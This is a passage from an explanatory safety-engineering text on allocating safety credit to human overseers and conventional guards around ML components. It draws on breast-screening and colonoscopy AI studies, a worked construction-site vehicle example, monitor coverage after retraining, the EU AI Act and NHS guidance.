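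Screening detected 81% of cancers with AI and 74% without, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. The gain in detection probably overstates the gain in protection, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within the two-year follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less screen reading to do and that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI.

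A trial like this measures how often cancers get past the whole workflow, so nobody has to estimate the AI's and the readers' miss rates separately. But it measures this only for the combination tested, which, according to ecancer, was one AI system, one type of mammography device and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The trial also doesn't show how much worse the AI could become before interval cancers increased.

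To set a requirement for triage, an engineer needs to know how many more cancers a second reader would have found. Suppose the AI gives low scores to 10% of cancers, and a lone reader misses 50% of these while two readers would have missed 40%. Triage then loses 1% of all cancers, and to offset that loss the AI's marks would have to help readers find as many extra cancers in the other images. If nobody reads the low-scoring images, the programme loses the 6% of all cancers that two readers would have found in them.

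### Prompts before and after the reader's verdict

Marks that appear while the radiologist is reading leave the most room for automation bias. Sossavi and colleagues found only two studies of such marks that were large enough. Their combined estimate is 31% more cancers detected, but the confidence interval runs from 10% fewer to 91% more.

An alert that appears after someone has made a first judgement cannot directly influence that judgement, although people who know that an alert may appear could still search less carefully. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied this arrangement at 12 German sites with about 460,000 women. The AI alerted radiologists who had judged a highly suspicious image normal. It issued 2,233 alerts among the women screened with AI. Radiologists accepted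 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and the study does not yet show how many of those women had cancer.

The same AI also labelled about 57% of all examinations "normal", and radiologists could see this label before they read the image. Among the labelled examinations, readers found 20 cancers in about 155,000 when at least one of them used the AI software, and 25 in about 107,000 when neither did. The detection rate was 45% lower with the software, which is what automation bias would produce. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, and some switched to another viewer for images without the label, so the groups may not be comparable. They also recalled women from the labelled examinations slightly more often when using the AI (1.2% against 1.1%), which does not suggest that they read less carefully.

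Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody read the examinations the AI labelled normal, the programme would still detect about 17% more cancers than ordinary double reading, because the AI's alerts found far more cancers than the 20 that readers would no longer find. The human check on the normal label contributed little in this study. But these numbers exclude cancers that both the AI and the readers missed, so 20 is only a lower limit on the AI's errors.

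de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, kept the AI's opinion from readers until they had finished ordinary double reading and arbitration. Among 10,889 women in Scotland, the AI then flagged 1,345 whom the readers had not recalled. Further review led to 55 recalls and 11 additional cancers, compared with 106 from routine screening. In this role the AI needs hardly any guarantee against misses, because the programme without it already has two human readers. Its main cost is false alarms, at about 122 extra reviews for each cancer found.

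De Vries and colleagues also simulated replacing some second readings with the AI, which could reduce the number of human readings by up to 31% overall. That version does rely on the AI to catch what the first reader misses, and they acknowledge that a simulation cannot fully capture how readers would change their behaviour.

### An AI reader and a human veto

When the AI replaces the second reader, the first reader doesn't see its output, so automation bias can't affect the first reading. Both can still miss the same difficult cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted partly by Google staff, tested a Google system on about 116,000 past British mammograms. Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40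 that the two humans had found.

Much of that advantage disappeared once the AI's findings needed human agreement. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had 22 readers arbitrate real past cases with the same system and counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together flagged about a third of the cancers that earlier screening had missed, roughly twice the share flagged by two human readers. Arbitration then removed about three quarters of these detections, and the final results were close to those of ordinary double reading.

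In 93 cases, the arbitrators overruled the AI when it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer. They had good reason in some of them, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where researchers knew the cancer's position. The arbitrators also correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, or 74%. In terms of the formula, arbitration cut the rate of false recalls reaching patients to about a quarter of the AI's rate, but it also blocked many early detections.

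A requirement that covers only this AI's detection rate would miss this problem. The AI also has to mark the right location and raise few enough false alarms that arbitrators take it seriously. Arbitration increased by 53% with the AI, although total reading time fell by an estimated 40%.

### Three policies for human credit

The simplest policy gives the human overseer no credit for catching the component's errors. The site vehicle's detector must then miss at most one person in 20,000, and anything the supervisor catches is extra margin. This suits encounters that leave the overseer only seconds to react, but it can also block useful systems. For example, the AI in the MASAI workflow would have to meet the screening programme's requirement alone, although Gommers told ecancer that the workflow still needs at least one radiologist. The policy is also not conservative when the overseer has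 a veto, because it ignores the correct detections that the overseer overrules.

A fixed cap limits the credit whatever the developer claims, and an inspector can check it easily. The tenfold cap that process plants use for alarm responses would permit the 10% assumption for the site supervisor. If the true rate is 60%, the vehicle would then fail six times as often as allowed. Even a cap of two would let the detector miss one person in 10,000, and the vehicle would exceed its limit by a fifth. A cap of 1.5 would be safe in this example, but nobody could know that without measuring how supervisors perform.

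The third policy bases the credit on planted errors. Engineers remove boxes from the supervisor's display while the automatic brakes remain ready to stop the vehicle, and count how often the supervisor reacts in time. If supervisors miss 50 of 100 planted errors and the trials are independent, the engineers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for such errors is below about 59%. Natural errors would take far too long to collect. With the detector at its limit of one miss in 12,000, it and the radar both miss the same person once in 60,000 encounters, so one site would need about 164 years to produce 100 such cases.

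However, planted errors make the supervisor's task unrealistic. Planting one a day among 100 encounters would make errors 600 times as common as in service, and supervisors would probably watch more carefully. Engineers can reduce this problem by continuing to plant errors for as long as the system is in use, so that supervisors are tested under their normal working conditions. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, because noticing that a box is missing from a worker in bright sunlight is little evidence that a supervisor would notice one missing from a worker half hidden by pipes.

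The design of *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* could help to explain such results. Second readers reviewed marks made by a person or an AI, and for half of the 220 women they did not know which. Comparing the two halves can separate the effect of a mark from the effect of knowing its source.

A miss rate measured in one place may not apply in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that the accuracy of AI alone varies too much between studies for a new programme to rely on the average without local testing. The checker's miss rate depends on both the AI and the staff, so it probably transfers even less well.

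Measured credit is the best of these policies when engineers can safely plant realistic errors, and they should use the upper end of the confidence interval. Adding a cap is still useful because it limits the damage if the planted errors were too easy to catch. Where such a test isn't possible, no credit is the safer default for a person who can only add protection.

### Can oversight excuse a flawed tool?

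The legal scholar Ben Green objects to relying on human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms by offering a false sense of security. The 10% assumption for the site supervisor likewise makes a detector that misses one person in 2,000 look acceptable, although neither the detector nor the supervisor has improved.

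People do correct some errors. The arbitrators in the study by Warren and colleagues rejected most of the AI's false recalls, and in the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI did no worse than two radiologists without it, within the trial's margin. Green was writing about government algorithms, though, and a radiologist with time, a clear image and a colleague to consult has advantages that many officials lack. These results support human oversight in the workflows tested, but they don't justify presuming that it works in general.

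In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail, instead of giving up on oversight. Green does not want to remove people from decisions either. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review. A safety engineer can meet the demand for evidence by measuring the credit for human oversight.

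Giving the human supervisor no credit in the allocation answers part of the objection, because the developer can no longer use the supervisor to justify a weak detector. But the supervisor's presence may still reassure the public, and the supervisor may still be blamed after an accident, as the operator in Tempe was.

### What the EU AI Act and the NHS ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls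 automation bias.

Article 14 does not set a maximum miss rate for the overseer or require anyone to measure it. Awareness of automation bias alone may not be enough, since training about it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's second experiment. A developer can therefore comply with the article and still have no basis for claiming safety credit. How much human involvement the Act requires is also open to interpretation. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, argues that the meaning of "overseen" needs defining and that the definition might eventually allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms.

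Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and in August 2027 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, which in the Act as first adopted included medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

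*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, the NHS supplement to AMLAS, comes closer to an allocation. It tells manufacturers to consider safety requirements for automation bias and for how people and machines work together when they derive requirements for the whole system, before they allocate any to the ML component. It also recommends involving health professionals in defining the scope of the safety work, and dividing responsibilities clearly between the manufacturer and the organisation that uses the product.

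The supplement also describes "soft constraints", such as trust, which manufacturers may have to judge largely by qualitative criteria. Automation bias, however, can be measured. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer could require that readers using a screening tool find at least 60% of the cancers the tool fails to mark, and test this with planted cases. The hospital would be responsible for staffing and reading time, and the manufacturer for the display.

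The manufacturer could then calculate the requirement on the model. Hawkins and colleagues say that the acceptable rates of true and false positives for an X-ray screening tool should take account of the checking and oversight in place. Suppose a programme may miss at most 4% of cancers and readers never dismiss a correct mark. If readers miss 40% of the unmarked cancers, the tool may leave up to 10% of cancers unmarked. If they miss 60%, the limit falls to 6.7%.

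## When an allocation stops being valid in service

The X-ray tool may leave 10% of cancers unmarked only as long as readers find 60% of those cancers. The 60% figure comes from one group of readers working with one version of the tool. All safety credit depends on the pairing of a component with its safeguard. A radar that catches 80% of one detector's misses may catch only half of another's, because the two detectors miss different people. Engineers can therefore invalidate the credit for a radar, a guard or a supervisor by changing something else in the system.

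### Retraining and an unchanged guard

Suppose, with invented figures, that a guard catches 99% of the people the site vehicle's detector misses in the open, but only 75% of those it misses behind stacked pipes. The vehicle may fail to stop in at most ten of every million encounters. The guard's coverage is the share of misses it handles in time. The table shows how coverage changes under two possible results of retraining the detector.

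| Per million encounters | Missed in the open | Missed behind pipes | Caught by the guard | Vehicle fails to stop | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 480 | 20 | 490 | 9.8 | 98% |
| Version A | 80 | 20 | 94 | 5.8 | 94% |
| Version B | 50 | 50 | 87 | 13 | 87% |

Versions A and B each miss a fifth as many people as the original. With version A, the vehicle's failures fall by a factor of only 1.7, because people behind pipes now make up 20% of the misses instead of 4%. Version B is worse than the original at finding people behind pipes, perhaps because most of the new training images showed open ground. With version B, the vehicle exceeds its limit even though the detector misses fewer people overall. An engineer who assumed coverage was still 98% would have predicted two failures in a million instead of 13.

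The vehicle cannot become less safe if, in every kind of encounter, the retrained detector misses no more people than the old one did and the guard still catches the same share of those missed. Comparing the two detectors on each kind of encounter is therefore better than comparing their overall scores, although it covers only the kinds that the engineers have listed.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove a car through a town, and a conventional software guard used lidar to trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five training stages and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios across four traffic levels. The car first drove without the guard until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same drive with the guard, which could brake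 only in the last two seconds before the crash, so that an earlier false alarm could not change what happened.

The clearest comparison is between the networks saved at stages 2 and 5.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Guard's coverage | Crashes per km with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
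| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the further training made the network safer on its own but raised the crash rate of the car with its guard. The rise was 4% in default traffic, which could easily be chance, and 18% with twice as many vehicles. An engineer who assumed that coverage had not changed would have underestimated the crash rate at stage 5 by an average of 39% over the four traffic levels.

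Without the guard, even the best network crashed the simulated car about once every three kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues expect that the numbers will not carry over to real cars, and they present the result only as proof that the effect can occur. The simulated guard could prevent crashes but could not cause one by braking needlessly. Training did help overall, since the guarded car crashed less at stage 5 than at stage 1 in all four levels of traffic.

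Even so, the result undermines estimating the accident rate by measuring the guard's coverage once and combining it with the network's failure rate after each update. That method would take far less testing than measuring the accident rate directly, but Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the network and guard together after every change. They also ask whether training the network on the guard's alerts would make the problem worse. That seems likely, since this training would focus on failures the guard already catches.

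### Lost practice and divided attention

People who work with an AI tool every day may get worse at working without it. This matters most when the safety case relies on a person as a fallback, for example if the site supervisor has to drive whenever dust disables the camera network.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a tool for marking possible polyps and used it on some days but not others. The study covered only examinations done without the tool, by 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the tool, these endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients.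 The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than the tool may have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took patients from their waiting lists instead. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible causes. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they were highest to begin with, which could partly be a return to their usual level after a few unusually good months.

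Budzyń and colleagues also report that when the endoscopists used the tool in the later months, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. This is further reason for caution, because the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, although the figure also fits a loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for.

A prospective Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the tool and in 27.2% after giving it up, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9%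 to 39.5% while they had the tool, but showed no clear lasting change after adjustment for differences between patients.

The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A human fallback is in the same position as the Polish endoscopists, because the tool is normally available and fails only occasionally. The Polish result is too weak to quantify the loss, but it is a good reason to retest people periodically without the tool.

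A change in the rota can also invalidate the credit that an allocation gives to human oversight. In the site vehicle's allocation, the supervisor catches 40% of the people whom both the detector and the radar have missed. If the company assigns two vehicles to each supervisor, who can watch only one at a time, the supervisor may catch just 20% on each. With the detector at its limit of one miss in 12,000 and the radar missing 20% of those people, the vehicle would fail 1.33 times in 100,000 encounters, a third more than its limit. With four vehicles per supervisor, it would fail 1.5 times in 100,000. New staff or longer shifts could have a similar effect, and equipment tests would not reveal it.

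### Readings that can mislead

Disagreement between channels is the easiest sign of trouble to observe. The vehicle can record each time the radar stops it for a person the detector missed. If both channels meet their allocations exactly, this happens about once in 15,000 encounters, so ten vehicles with 100 encounters a day each would record about two a month.

But a disagreement shows a miss by one channel only when the other detects the person. If the radar deteriorates and starts to miss the same people as the detector, the number of disagreements falls, just as it would if the detector had improved. To tell these two cases apart, the site needs information from outside both channels, such as workers' reports of near misses. Reviewing a random tenth of the recordings would help little, because the ten vehicles would produce a joint miss only once every 60 days, and the review would find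 one about every 600 days.

Counts of guard interventions have the same weakness. In the retraining example, the guard caught 490 people with the original detector, 94 with version A and 87 with version B. The count fell sharply after both updates, even though one made the vehicle safer and the other took it over its limit. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) separates a monitor's safety gain, measured against the model working alone, from the residual hazard, measured against an ideal model. The gain shrinks as a model improves, so the residual hazard is the better measure of whether an update was safe.

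Engineers should count false stops separately from justified ones. A rise in false stops may mean a sensor is dirty, and it also gives the site's managers a motive to make the guard less sensitive, which would lower its coverage.

Planted errors test supervisors directly. Supervisors earlier missed 50 of 100, just few enough to support the assumed miss rate of 60%. If they miss 55 of 100 in a later round, the 95% upper limit rises to about 63%, and the evidence no longer supports that assumption, even though the observed rate is still below 60%. The engineers should act then, without waiting for proof that the assumption is false.

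Response times can give an earlier warning if engineers check the slowest responses as well as the average. If supervisors usually brake within 1.5 seconds but the slowest tenth of responses lengthens from two seconds to four, more encounters end before the supervisor acts, even though the average rises by only about 0.2 seconds.

### Thresholds tied to claims

A measurement becomes a safety performance indicator when engineers attach it to a claim in the safety case and set a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby, who take the idea from Johansson and Koopman, give the example of a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians, with a supporting claim that it keeps at least a metre away from them. Violations of that supporting claim are much more common than collisions, so they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous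 products, contains extensive requirements for such indicators.

If one car often comes too close, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, and repairing them may be enough. If cars across the whole fleet do so, the design or the safety case is probably wrong. For ten site vehicles, the indicators might look like this, again with illustrative thresholds:

| Claim | Measurement | Reading that reopens the allocation |
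|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most one person in 12,000 | People the radar caught after the detector missed them | Six or more in a month, when two are expected |
| The radar fails for at most 20% of the people the detector misses | Staged encounters that are hard for both channels | A clear rise above the 25% failure rate assumed for these encounters |
| The supervisor overlooks at most 60% of the people both channels miss | Planted errors | A 95% upper limit above 60% |
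| Each supervisor watches one vehicle | Shift records | Any shift with more vehicles than supervisors |

If the detector were exactly at its limit, six or more events would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 50. A lower threshold would detect a real problem sooner but would more often reopen the allocation when nothing was wrong.

Engineers should reopen the allocation when they plan to retrain the detector, replace the radar or move the vehicles to another site, without waiting for an indicator to change. The indicators are meant to catch changes that nobody planned or noticed, such as a new type of reflective clothing that confuses both channels.

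### Gaining confidence one period at a time

Operating records can also support an allocation. Bootstrapping uses each period of safe operation to justify the next. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a system must run for a billion hours over its lifetime without a critical failure, but the few copies in use during the first year will run for only 100,000 hours. Given strong evidence that the design contains no faults, conservative Bayesian inference can use a failure-free record to support a prediction ten times as long, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin. The first year's experience then supports a larger fleet in the second, and about five such steps reach a billion hours.

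*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same reasoning for aircraft. An aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights, but its makers might complete only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those test flights can support confidence in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative estimate of the chance of completing a limited future period without failure.

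Koopman objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence, as theirs does. They concede his point that it exposes early users to greater risk, because the early evidence supports only a weaker claim about the failure rate. They argue that this is ethically sound because the initial risk is already tolerable and experience then reduces the estimate further.

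That reply works only if the engineers show that the initial risk is tolerable for each person exposed to it. Confidence that a small fleet will have no accident is not enough. A site vehicle that fails once in 10,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 without a failure, but each worker it meets faces ten times the permitted risk of one failure in 100,000 encounters. Those workers may never have agreed to be early users. The vehicle would have to meet the limit from the first day, and bootstrapping could only strengthen the evidence that it does.

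The need for prior confidence is an even greater obstacle for ML. Every learned pedestrian detector misses some people, so bootstrapping cannot begin with the detector alone. It could begin with a simple conventional guard, because engineers can examine its design, but only if the guard covers the hazard.

Bootstrapping also assumes that no failures occur. If one does, it may be an early sign of a more serious problem. Airlines and manufacturers report and investigate incidents, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. The model depends on plausible assumptions about repairs. Engineers would have to check those assumptions for ML, because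 retraining a neural network to fix one failure may create others.

### What survives a model update

Bloomfield and Rushby include software updates among the changes that can make past operation an unreliable guide to future operation. Strictly, a retrained detector is a new component, so its predecessor's operating record cannot support claims about it without a further argument. One of the argument templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) covers such changes, with separate claims that the agreed change is adequate and that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly.

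Some of the old evidence can count if engineers have reason to believe that the new system is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a related case, in which the software stays the same but the vehicle moves to different operating conditions. The assessor starts 80% confident that the vehicle meets its reliability target. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, that confidence is 84% if the assessor ignores the earlier record, and about 90% if the assessor also counts 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions. Further evidence from the old conditions adds almost nothing, because the assessor is still unsure whether the two sets of conditions are comparable.

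When a detector is retrained, the "no worse" assumption has to hold for the whole vehicle. Version B was a better detector than the original but made the vehicle less safe, so evidence that the detector had improved would not justify carrying over the vehicle's record.

With credit for both the radar and the supervisor, the detector needs 36,000 failure-free encounters to support its limit. Ten vehicles provide about 30,000 a month, so starting the trial again takes more than a month. A company that retrained the detector every month and relied only on new encounters would replace each version before its trial was complete.

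If the vehicles store what the cameras and the radar registered, engineers can shorten this work by running the new detector on past encounters and checking whether the radar caught the people the detector misses. This directly measures how the new detector and the radar perform together, but the engineers must keep those recordings out of the training data and need a separate record of who was there. Recordings cannot show how supervisors will behave with the new detector's display, so the engineers would have to repeat the planted-error tests for each version.
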